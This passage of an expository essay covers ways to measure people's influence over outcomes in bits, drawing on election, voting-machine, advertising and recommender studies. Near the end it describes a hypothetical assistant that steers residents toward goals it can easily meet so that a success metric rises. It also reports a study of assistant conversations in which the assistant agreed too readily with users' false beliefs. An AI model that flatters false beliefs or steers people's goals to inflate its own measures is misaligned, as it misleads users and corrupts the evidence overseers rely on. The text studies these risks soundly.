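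After near-tied races, Democratic winners scored about 48 points higher than Republican winners on a 100-point scale of how liberally they voted. A narrow Democratic win also raised the party's chance of winning the seat in the next election by about 48 percentage points. If voters merely elect policies, the average score in that next term should rise by 0.48 × 48, or about 23 points, because a Democrat is more likely to hold the seat. If voters also affect policies, the Democrats' stronger position should push both parties' candidates to the left and raise the score by more than 23 points. The actual rise was about 21, so *Do voters affect or elect policies?* concludes that a party's electoral strength has no effect on how legislators vote.

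If only the winner's party affects how a representative votes, a district in a two-party race can have at most one bit of influence over the representative's voting record, however large the majority or detailed the voters' views. If the size of the majority also matters, the limit can be higher.

The assumption that near-tied districts are alike may be wrong. Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon reported in 2011 that narrow winners of House races tended to have more money and experience than narrow losers, and were more often incumbents. Button, in *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?'*, repeated the analysis with newer methods and checked whether one party won suspiciously many close races. FORRT's *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists Button's replication as successful. But counting each party's narrow wins can't detect an advantage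 that incumbents of both parties share.

*How Do Voters Matter?* reports a different result, comparing districts whose share of Democrats changed when states redrew the maps after a census. More Democrats in a district led to more left-wing voting by its representative, partly because a Democrat was more likely to win, but also because individual representatives changed how they voted.

These results may be compatible, because representatives might respond to residents' views but not to their own party's prospects. A narrow win changes those prospects without changing what the district's residents want, while a new boundary brings in different residents. The politicians who draw the maps may choose which districts to change with the representatives' future behaviour in mind, which would weaken the evidence from redistricting.

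### Mayors whose party made no difference

Close mayoral races in US cities gave a very different result. In *Do Political Parties Matter?*, Ferreira and Gyourko (2009) found that electing a Democrat instead of a Republican had no effect on the size of city government, how it divided its spending, or crime. The 2007 version of their study covered 4,543 elections in 413 cities between 1950 and 2005, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Their later paper, *Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?*, found no effect on housing supply either.

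If a comparison of narrow winners finds that the mayor's party makes no difference to policy, the channel from votes to policy doesn't necessarily have zero capacity. Candidates of both parties may promise exactly what the middle voter wants and keep their promises, in which case voters have a great deal of influence, which they exert before anybody casts a ballot. The comparison can't distinguish such a city from one where outside pressure leaves every mayor the same few options and voters have almost no influence.

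Ferreira and Gyourko find the most evidence that the cause is competition between neighbouring localities, in which residents and firms can leave a city whose taxes or services they dislike. People would then influence a city partly by moving, which an election study doesn't vary. In the housing paper they interpret the lack of partisan effects as a sign that cities follow the median voter.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Political Parties Do Matter in U.S. Cities ... For Their Unfunded Pensions*, Dippel (2019) used the same kind of comparison and found that public employees' pension benefits grew faster under Democratic mayors, while contributions to pay for them fell behind. A city's current budget can look the same under both parties while its pension debts differ. One well-measured effect is enough to show that the mayor's party has some influence, but showing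 that it has none would require checking every outcome that matters.

### Voting machines in Brazil

*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) studies a change in whose votes counted, whereas election studies usually use variation in who wins. Brazil's paper ballots required voters to write a candidate's name or number, although 23% of adults couldn't read or write a simple note. In 1998, voters in the state of São Paulo chose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature. Election officials discarded a large share of ballots as blank or invalid.

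Electronic machines let voters type a number, see the candidate's photograph and correct mistakes. There weren't enough machines for everyone in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. At that threshold, the share of ballots that counted jumped from about 78% to 90%, but turnout didn't change. There was no comparable jump in 1994, when everybody used paper, or in 2002, when everybody used machines. The effect was about 15 percentage points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 in the others.

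Municipalities couldn't easily have manipulated their voter counts to cross the threshold, because the government announced it in May 1998 and based it on registrations from 1996. The estimate strictly applies only to places with about 40,500 voters, and Fujiwara cautions that elections in large cities may work differently.

Estimating the effect on policy required a second comparison, between states, because state governments set the budgets rather than municipalities. In a state with 80% of its voters in municipalities above the threshold, 80% switched to machines in 1998 and the other 20% in 2002. In a state with only 20% above it, the proportions were reversed. If counting more poor people's votes raises health spending, spending should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002.

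Fujiwara found this reversal. A complete switch to machines raised the share of a state's budget spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points (standard error 0.8), from 7.9% before the change. The share of babies with low birthweight fell by about half a percentage point among mothers without primary schooling, but Fujiwara found no appreciable change among more educated mothers.

These estimates come from 27 states. They assume that no other influence favoured health spending in states with large municipalities after 1998 and then reversed after 2002, and the threshold itself can't guarantee this. Fujiwara considers such an influence unlikely because its timing would have to match the elections. General economic conditions didn't follow the same pattern.

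This is stronger evidence of a group's influence on a collective outcome than the close-election studies, because the machines affected about a tenth of the electorate at once and the outcome was a government budget. The voters didn't choose between paper and machines, but anyone can cast a blank ballot. The comparison therefore approximates the choice these voters had as a group between voting as they wished and leaving their ballots blank, assuming that politicians would react to deliberate blanks as they did to accidental ones.

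### Instruments

Sometimes chance changes an action in only some cases. Suppose a lottery gives half of all towns free buses on polling day. The share of towns that vote yes is 50% without buses and 70% with them. The share where councils adopt the measure is 50% without buses and 60% with them.

The buses are an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. They changed the vote in 20% of towns and raised adoption by 10 percentage points overall. Among the towns whose vote changed, a yes vote therefore raised adoption by 10/20, or 50 percentage points.

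A channel needs the two adoption rates as well as the difference between them, and these can be recovered in the same way:

| Share of all towns | Without buses | With buses | Change | Adoption rate in switching towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes, council adopts | 40% | 54% | +14 points | 14/20 = 70% after a yes |
| Vote no, council adopts | 10% | 6% | −4 points | 4/20 = 20% after a no |

The capacity for the switching towns, which are 20% of the total, is 0.19 bits. Nobody can identify these towns individually, because each town's vote was observed either with the buses or without them, never both. The other 80% would have voted the same way regardless, so the lottery provides no evidence about how their councils respond. Since capacity is never negative, the average across all towns is at least 0.2 × 0.19, or about 0.04 bits.

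The calculation assumes that the buses caused no town to switch from yes to no and influenced the council only through the result of the vote. The second assumption would be false if a high turnout made councillors nervous whichever side won. Data can occasionally show that an assumption is false. If the share of towns that voted yes and got the measure had risen by 25 points, the adoption rate in switching towns would come out at 125%, which is impossible. But a rate between zero and 100% doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

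A threshold can serve as an instrument when places don't follow the rule perfectly. Seven Brazilian municipalities below 40,500 voters obtained voting machines anyway, too few to affect Fujiwara's results. It would be riskier to use the machines as an instrument for counted votes and calculate how much each extra vote improved babies' health. Fujiwara warns that this is valid only if the machines changed no other policy that affects births.

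### From an average effect to bits

Most of these studies report a difference in averages. For a yes/no outcome, each average is an adoption rate, which fully specifies one row of the channel, so the two averages determine the channel's capacity.

Averages don't determine the capacity for an outcome such as spending. Suppose councils always spend 10 million after a yes vote, while after a no vote half spend nothing and half spend 20 million. The average is 10 million in both cases, so a study of averages would find no effect. But anyone who saw the budget would know how the town had voted, so the capacity is one bit.

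A large average effect can also be mistaken for high empowerment. If one council in a thousand responds to a yes vote by spending an enormous sum, the average effect on spending can be huge even though the budgets contain almost no information about the vote's result.

Averages do give a lower bound on capacity when the outcome has fixed limits, as a budget share does. Suppose that after seeing a state's health share, someone draws a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals that share. The result depends on the voters' action only through the health share, so it can't contain more information about that action than the share does. For each of the voters' two actions, the overall chance of winning is the average health share under that action. The capacity for the health share is therefore at least the capacity of a yes/no channel with those two rates.

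For Brazil, average health shares of 7.9% and 11.3% imply a capacity of at least about 0.002 bits. The actual capacity could be far higher, depending on how much health shares vary for other reasons. If shares were normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the value measured across states and terms, the capacity would be about 0.14 bits. If a state's share varied by only one point for other reasons, the same effect would give a capacity of more than 0.8 bits.

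For the House, the 48-point gap on a 100-point scale implies at least 0.17 bits of mutual information between the party a near-tied district elects and its representative's voting record.

An analyst with enough data can do better by estimating the effect on a series of yes/no outcomes, such as whether the health share exceeds 8%, 9% or 10%. Together, these estimates trace out the full distribution of the health share on each side of the threshold. With only 27 states, the curves would be too rough to give a reliable estimate of capacity.

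### Checks against real lotteries

Researchers have tested regression discontinuity through *within-study comparisons*, in which they estimate the same effect at the same threshold twice, once from a randomised trial and once from the threshold rule. Duncan Chaplin and colleagues pooled 15 such comparisons in 2018 and found that the two methods differed by less than 0.01 standard deviations on average. Individual comparisons varied more, especially those with small samples.

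Estimates from close elections can be wrong. Ari Hyytinen and colleagues studied Finnish municipal elections, in which officials draw lots when candidates tie. Winning a seat by lottery didn't improve a candidate's chances at the next election. Conventional regression discontinuity estimates wrongly showed a moderate advantage for winners, while methods that correct for curvature in the data near the threshold for winning matched the lottery results.

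This matters for Button's replication, which fits straight lines near the threshold. It is less of a concern for Fujiwara's study of the Brazilian voting machines, which also fitted straight lines, because the jump in counted votes stayed at about 12 points when the comparison used only municipalities within 5,000 voters of the threshold. None of these tests checks the comparison between states that the health result relies on.

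### Why the results don't add up to a joint capacity

At best, a threshold lets an analyst estimate two rows of a channel for places near it. The analyst uses outcomes just below the threshold to estimate what follows one action, and outcomes just above it to estimate what follows the other. This works for a population's influence if the population could bring about the change at the threshold and the analyst recovers the distribution of outcomes as well as the average.

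A close House race meets the first condition for one district. But the other 434 seats stay as they were, and flipping one seat in a House divided 250 to 185 will rarely change a law. Voters across the country could flip a hundred seats together and change many laws, but comparisons of single seats, however many are combined, don't include a case where many seats flip at once.

Studying one office at a time can miss joint influence, just as experimenting on one voter at a time can. Suppose a city can build a tram only if both the mayor and the council support it. Researchers compare close mayoral races in years when the council opposes the tram, and close council races in years when the mayor opposes it. Neither comparison finds any effect, yet voters have one bit of influence because they can get the tram by electing supporters to both offices.

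Finding the joint capacity would require records of each combination of winners, from elections in which chance decided every office. If 5% of races are close enough to treat as chance, and closeness in one race is unrelated to closeness in another, two given races will both be close in one election year out of 400, and ten given races will all be close in about one out of ten trillion.

The existing studies also concern different people, places and outcomes, so results from evenly split House districts, US cities and Brazilian states can't supply the rows of one channel. An analyst could chain one study's estimate of voters' effect on legislators with another's estimate of legislators' effect on laws only if the second study varied legislators' votes in the same way that voters did in the first.

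Repeating one design over several decades would be more useful for detecting a decline. A researcher could track the gap between the voting records of narrow Democratic and narrow Republican winners to see whether a district's choice of party still changes how its representative votes. A widening gap would need careful interpretation, because the choice carries more bits if the parties move further apart, even for voters who dislike both.

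## Logs of digital platforms and AI assistants

A large online platform chooses what to show people billions of times a day and records what they do next. Platforms also run many randomised experiments, so researchers can estimate an effect from ordinary logs, as an outsider would have to, and check the estimate against an experiment on the same users.

### Advertising logs and 663 experiments

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) ran this check on 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered about 7.3 million users. Facebook randomly barred some of these users from seeing the ad, then recorded whether each user took a step such as viewing a page, adding a product to a cart or buying it. The *lift* is the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of that step among people who saw it. Not every eligible user saw the ad, so the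 paper used the random assignment as an instrument, as with the free buses on polling day.

Gordon and colleagues then discarded the control group and compared eligible users who saw the ad with eligible users who didn't, as an analyst without an experiment would have to. These groups differ because Facebook's ad auction favours users who seem likely to respond. To correct for this, the researchers applied two methods to more than 5,000 variables for each user, including age, interests, earlier purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how the user would respond. Propensity score matching compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning also models the outcome and corrects for errors that flexible models tend to introduce.

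| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as a page view | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods greatly overestimated the effect of the ads, and the error is larger when the effect is measured in bits. Suppose 1.29% of the people who saw an ad visit the advertiser's page. A lift of 29% means that 1% would have visited anyway, so the capacity from the ad to the visit is 0.00013 bits. A lift of 83% means that only 0.7% would have visited anyway, so the capacity is 0.0006 bits, nearly five times as high.

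Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. They argue that overlap was probably adequate, since who sees an ad depends partly on chance, for example on whether one user scrolls further than another or the advertiser's daily budget runs out. But the logs lacked a record of each auction. An analyst would need to know what information the system had about the user at that moment, whether the ad entered the auction, whether it won and whether it then appeared on the screen. Platforms typically don't keep all this, partly because storing it would be expensive. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that had such records from a purpose-built bidding system and produced an estimate that matched an experiment. Logs can apparently replace an experiment when they record how the system made its choices, but few institutions keep records that detailed.

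### Links that friends share

Eckles and Bakshy (2017) had more success studying social influence on Facebook. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, they asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. In an experiment, Facebook hid a small random selection of friends' links. Users shared 0.130% of the links they saw from friends and 0.019% of those that Facebook hid, so seeing the link made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

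Without the experiment, an analyst would compare people whose friends had posted a link with people whose friends hadn't. This comparison suggests that exposure makes sharing 28.5 times as likely, because friends tend to have the same interests and would often have shared the same links anyway. Eckles and Bakshy then adjusted for different sets of facts about each user:

| Facts used in the adjustment | Overestimate of the ratio |
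|---|---|
| None | 320% |
| Age and gender | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 195% |
| The same, plus earlier sharing from the same website | 29% |
| The same, plus earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | just under 10% |

Most of the improvement came from one variable, how often the user had recently shared links from the same website. Thousands of other variables helped less. Eckles and Bakshy warn that this is a problem for studies of rare or new behaviour, where people have no such history. It is a particular problem for estimating empowerment, which includes actions that people have seldom or never taken.

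The two Facebook studies are closer in accuracy than they look. Even the fullest adjustment by Eckles and Bakshy underestimated the rate of sharing without exposure by about 9%. This hardly matters when the true effect is to multiply sharing by nearly seven. But if the true lift had been 5%, like the median for late steps in the advertising experiments, the same error would have produced an estimate of 15%. The median lifts imply that double machine learning underestimated the corresponding rates in those experiments by roughly 15% to 30%. Its errors were larger, but the small true effects made the difference between the studies look much greater than it was.

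Many political effects are also small. In the Michigan example, calls from constituents raised a legislator's support from 76% to 88%. If an analyst working from logs underestimated the 76% by the same 9%, the estimated effect would rise from 12 points to about 19, and the estimated capacity from 0.018 bits to about 0.04. An adjustment good enough to show that friends influence each other could therefore be too crude to detect a decline in the public's influence over several decades.

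### Steering users without randomness

Outside auditors often can't run experiments on a platform, and its algorithm may leave nothing to chance. If it always recommends the same videos to users with the same history, the records have no overlap. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that outside events can sometimes supply the missing variation. Their model has two equations:

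xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is what a user consumes in week t, plus anything else that influences both consumption and the platform. The platform's action is uₜ, for example the number of news videos it recommends, and ξₜ is an outside shock, such as a sudden news event. The functions f and r describe how consumption and recommendations carry over from the previous week, g is the platform's effect on the user, and h is the user's effect on the platform.

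Cheng and colleagues define the *steerability of consumption* as the change in average consumption when the platform switches from action u to action u′:

E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u′)] − E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u)].

An invented example shows why one shock isn't enough. Measure everything as a difference from its usual level, and suppose that

xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.2uₜ₋₁ + ξₜ and uₜ = xₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁.

If the only shock came last week, recommendations rose by exactly as much as viewing did. This week's viewing is then 0.7 times last week's, and nobody can tell how much of the 0.7 comes from habit and how much comes from the platform's influence.

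The example can be extended with a shock two weeks ago. Ann had no shock then and a shock of 1 last week, so last week her viewing was 1 and her recommendations were 1. Ben had a shock of 1 two weeks ago and 0.3 last week. His viewing last week was also 1, but his recommendations were 1.5 because the platform was still responding to the earlier shock. This week Ann's viewing is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.8. They had the same viewing last week, so Ben's extra 0.5 recommendations must have caused his extra 0.1 of viewing. This gives the correct effect of 0.2 per recommendation, even though the platform never acted at random.

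Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive periods are enough in general to determine the effect from the records, if the shocks can take any value and the platform is "responsive". Responsive roughly means that changes in consumption can push later recommendations to any level by way of r. A platform whose action depends only on current consumption, and not on its own previous recommendations, isn't responsive. With fewer than two shocks, there are always starting conditions under which the records can't determine the effect.

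The model assumes that only the previous period matters, that effects are additive, and that shocks in different periods are independent. The last assumption would often fail in politics. An election campaign raises interest in news for weeks, and a platform's staff may promote election coverage because they know the campaign will continue. Recommendations and later viewing would then rise together even if the recommendations had no effect.

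Cheng and colleagues used US avocado sales, with price as the action, to show why they want to adjust for only one earlier period. They divided prices and sales into high and low. When they adjusted for one earlier period of sales, every group included both high and low prices. When they adjusted for nine, 73 of the 145 groups had no high prices. This supports the claim that a shorter history improves overlap, but nobody can say how accurate the resulting estimates are without an experiment on avocado prices.

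Steerability measures a platform's influence over people, whereas empowerment concerns the influence people themselves have. In the same equations, the function h describes users' influence on the platform, but Cheng and colleagues treat it mainly as a step towards estimating g. A platform that responded strongly to its users but had little effect on them would have low steerability, even though its users might have a great deal of influence.

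Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, also measure influence over people. They define *performative power* as the largest average change that a firm could cause in its users' behaviour by choosing a different action:

P = max over f of the average, over users, of E[dist(z, z_f)],

where z is a user's present behaviour, z_f is the behaviour that would follow action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. Like capacity, this is a maximum over actions, so measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound. They use an earlier estimate that moving a search advertisement from the second position to the first gains it 0.0048 clicks per impression, which is 21% above the second position's rate of 0.02326. Performative power over clicks is therefore at least 0.0048, provided that the ads one person sees don't affect another person's clicks. In bits,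 the choice of position has a capacity of only about 0.00017 per impression.

A firm can use this power to make people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning*, in which a platform improves its predictions by better fitting current behaviour, from *steering*, in which it changes the behaviour to suit its objectives. A music service could learn that a listener likes jazz, or it could recommend the same few songs until the listener wants nothing else. Its predictions would be accurate in both cases, so accuracy is poor evidence that a system is following its users' wishes.

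### What users can make a recommender do

A recommender is unusual among systems that people might want to influence, because its response to every action exists as a computer program. Anyone with access to the program can calculate what would happen if users behaved differently. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, use this to calculate *stochastic reachability*, which is the highest chance a user can create of being shown a particular item:

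ρ* = max over a of P(item recommended | user takes action a).

The actions might be changing old ratings or rating new films. The *lift* is this maximum divided by the chance when the user does nothing special. Curmei and colleagues prove that, for several common types of recommender, finding the maximum is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently.

Suppose a recommender scores a documentary 3 and a thriller 4, and picks each with probability proportional to e^(β × score). A higher β makes the choice less random. A user can raise the documentary's score to at most 3.5 by changing some old ratings.

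| Recommender | Chance of the documentary at first | Highest chance | Lift | Capacity, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More random (β = 1) | 27% | 38% | 1.4 | 0.010 |
| Less random (β = 4) | 1.8% | 12% | 6.6 | 0.032 |

The capacity here is for a choice between changing the ratings and leaving them alone. The more random recommender gives the user a better chance of seeing the documentary, but much of that chance does not depend on what the user does. Lift and capacity are both higher for the less random recommender. It is easy to confuse the chance of seeing an item with the user's influence over that chance. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with film ratings in which lifts reached the thousands for some items with a less random recommender, but only about ten at best with a more random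 one. Yet the paper concludes that randomness increases users' control.

Reachability can also distinguish the effects of users' habits from the limits of the system. Curmei and colleagues examined two recommenders trained on a million film ratings, both of which favoured films with high average ratings. The first scores a film by its similarity to others the user has rated. The correlation between a film's average rating and its availability was 0.95 by default and 0.94 when every user did everything possible to reach each film, so users could do almost nothing about the bias. The second represents users and films as short lists of numbers. Its correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57, so users' own behaviour was responsible for part of the bias.

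These calculations change one user's behaviour and hold everyone else's fixed. The 2024 framework adds a measure of *instability*, which is how far one user can change what another user sees. In its tests, most pairs of users had an instability close to either zero or one, so some people's recommendations depended almost entirely on another user's ratings. Allowing users five rounds of ratings instead of one gave them more control over both their own recommendations and other people's.

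An auditor without access to the recommender's code can estimate reachability by submitting many different sets of ratings and observing the recommendations. But this is an experiment on the recommender, and ordinary logs contain only the ratings that users gave. The choice of outcome matters as much here as it did for the councils. A user who can get any film recommended may still have no say in what data the company collects or which films it buys.

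### A lower bound from goals that people meet

The chance of reaching a film is an example of the chance of attaining a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a lower bound on empowerment that uses two statistics about such goals, and an analyst can calculate both from logs.

In a hypothetical example, residents use an AI assistant to deal with their council. In each case the resident wants a parking permit, a new bin, a repaired streetlight or a pruned tree, and the four goals are equally common. P is the share of cases in which the resident gets what they wanted. K is the average number of the four things that happen per case, whether or not the resident wanted them. If P is 0.7 and K is 1.2, residents get what they wanted in 70% of cases, and the council does an average of 0.5 other things per case, such as pruning a tree for a resident who wanted a bin.

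The proof first pairs each resident's goal with the outcome of that resident's case. As with the pair-matching estimators, the mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of real and shuffled pairs. The proof then reduces each pair to whether the outcome satisfies the goal. It does with probability P in real pairs and K/N in shuffled pairs, because an outcome that satisfies K of the N equally likely goals has a K/N chance of satisfying one chosen at random.

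Reducing the pairs to a yes/no answer discards information, which can't make the two sets easier to tell apart. The mutual information between goals and outcomes is therefore at least the divergence between the two answers:

I(G; S) ≥ P log₂ [ P / (K/N) ] + (1 − P) log₂ [ (1 − P) / (1 − K/N) ],

where G is the goal and S is everything that happens in the case. For the residents, K/N is 1.2/4, or 0.3, so

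0.7 log₂(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.7) = 0.856 − 0.367 = 0.49 bits.

The last step connects this to empowerment. If a resident's goal can affect the outcome only through what the resident does, the outcome can't contain more information about the goal than the resident's actions put there. The most that those actions could put there is the empowerment, which must therefore be at least 0.49 bits. (Residents react to the assistant's replies as they go, so the full proof uses a version of mutual information for actions that respond to earlier events.)

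This is much simpler than training a neural network on budgets. It needs no model of how the council works, it allows goals to overlap, and the two averages it uses are easy to estimate. With 1,000 cases, the sampling error in P would put the bound between about 0.42 and 0.57 bits. The formula also converts reachability into bits. Suppose an audit finds that a user can raise the chance of each of four films appearing to 0.7. If the recommender shows one film at a time, K is at most 1, so the user has at least 0.64 bits of influence over what appears.

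The bound measures departure from chance in either direction, so it is also positive when people reliably fail. If residents never got the thing they wanted but always got one of the other three, the bound would be 0.42 bits. An analyst should therefore report whether P is above or below K/N.

### When the system influences the goals

The bound is valid only if the analyst knows what each person wanted and the system didn't influence those goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the distribution of goals was fixed before the interaction and doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves. This assumption can easily fail for real assistants and platforms.

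In the simplest case, the assistant persuades every resident to ask for a parking permit, and the council gives everyone one. Goals and outcomes then share no information, because every resident has the same goal and the same outcome. But P and K are both 1, and the formula with four goals gives 2 bits. An analyst could catch this mistake by checking how common each goal is and calculating the chance rate from those frequencies, instead of assuming that all four goals are equally common.

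A subtler kind of steering passes that check. Suppose that in half of all cases the assistant picks one of the four services at random, persuades the resident to want it and then arranges it, whatever the resident says. In the other half, the resident has their own goal, but the council ignores it and provides one of the four services at random. Every goal is equally common. Residents get what they want in all of the first half and a quarter of the second, so P is 0.625, and K is 1. The formula gives 0.45 bits, almost as much as in the original example, although no resident has any influence over which service they get.

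In this example the assistant is a confounder, but outside circumstances can be too. For instance, residents might ask for a new streetlight when they see a crew already replacing lights nearby. The proof allows for circumstances that everybody can see, if the analyst calculates the bound separately for each one, but logs rarely contain everything that residents know.

Labelling the goals is another weak point. People often don't state what they want, so an analyst might use a language model to infer it from the conversation. If the model is also given the outcome, it may label a resident who received a bin as having wanted one, which would make P close to 1 by construction. The labels should come from what people said before the assistant replied, although an earlier conversation may already have influenced what they said.

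An auditor could solve all of these problems by assigning one of the four goals at random to each of 1,000 volunteers, asking them to pursue it through the assistant and recording the results. The assistant couldn't have influenced the goals in advance, and the volunteers' knowledge of the streetlight crew wouldn't matter. The bound would then be valid for the average volunteer, but it would come from a field experiment rather than logs.

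Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor a system but warn against training on it, because rewarding a system for its own measurement makes the measurement unreliable. An assistant trained to raise P could learn to give people what they want, but it could also learn to steer them toward wanting things it can easily provide. The result would also cover only the listed goals. Residents who get their bins and permits may still have no influence on taxes or on whether the council uses the assistant. The 0.49 bits also depend on the assistant continuing to do what residents ask.

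### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two others also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments aren't authentic, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead them about the wildlife there, pressure them to put the economy first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

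A transcript rarely shows a person's true values, so the study mainly measures "disempowerment potential" (unrelated to potential empowerment), or signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test with only four levels, since a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

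Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The assistant typically agreed too readily with something the user already believed, for example that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Severe potential for distorting values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

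The researchers also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, such as users who regretted sending a message the assistant wrote for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

None of these figures is an estimate of capacity, because the study doesn't compare what would have happened if users had acted differently, and its definition deliberately excludes how much power a person has. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation by understanding it correctly and acting on their own values, though that prisoner's empowerment in bits might be close to zero. A president with delusional beliefs would be severely disempowered under the study's definition but could have an enormous capacity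 to change the world.

Empowerment measures how much people's actions can influence outcomes, while the conversation study examines whether those actions still express what people believe and value. In the town example, suppose bad advice leads one town in ten to vote against its real wishes, whichever way it leans. Councils respond to votes as before, so the capacity from votes to decisions is still 0.398 bits, but the capacity from wishes to decisions falls to about 0.24 bits. If the advice reversed only one vote in a thousand, the capacity from wishes to decisions would be 0.396 bits. Effects as rare as the severe ones in the study would therefore do little damage unless they were concentrated in important decisions or became much more common.

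Among conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The assistant, the kinds of people who submit ratings, or their trust in AI may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction ratings, which companies already collect in large numbers, could rise while people's actions drift further from their own values.
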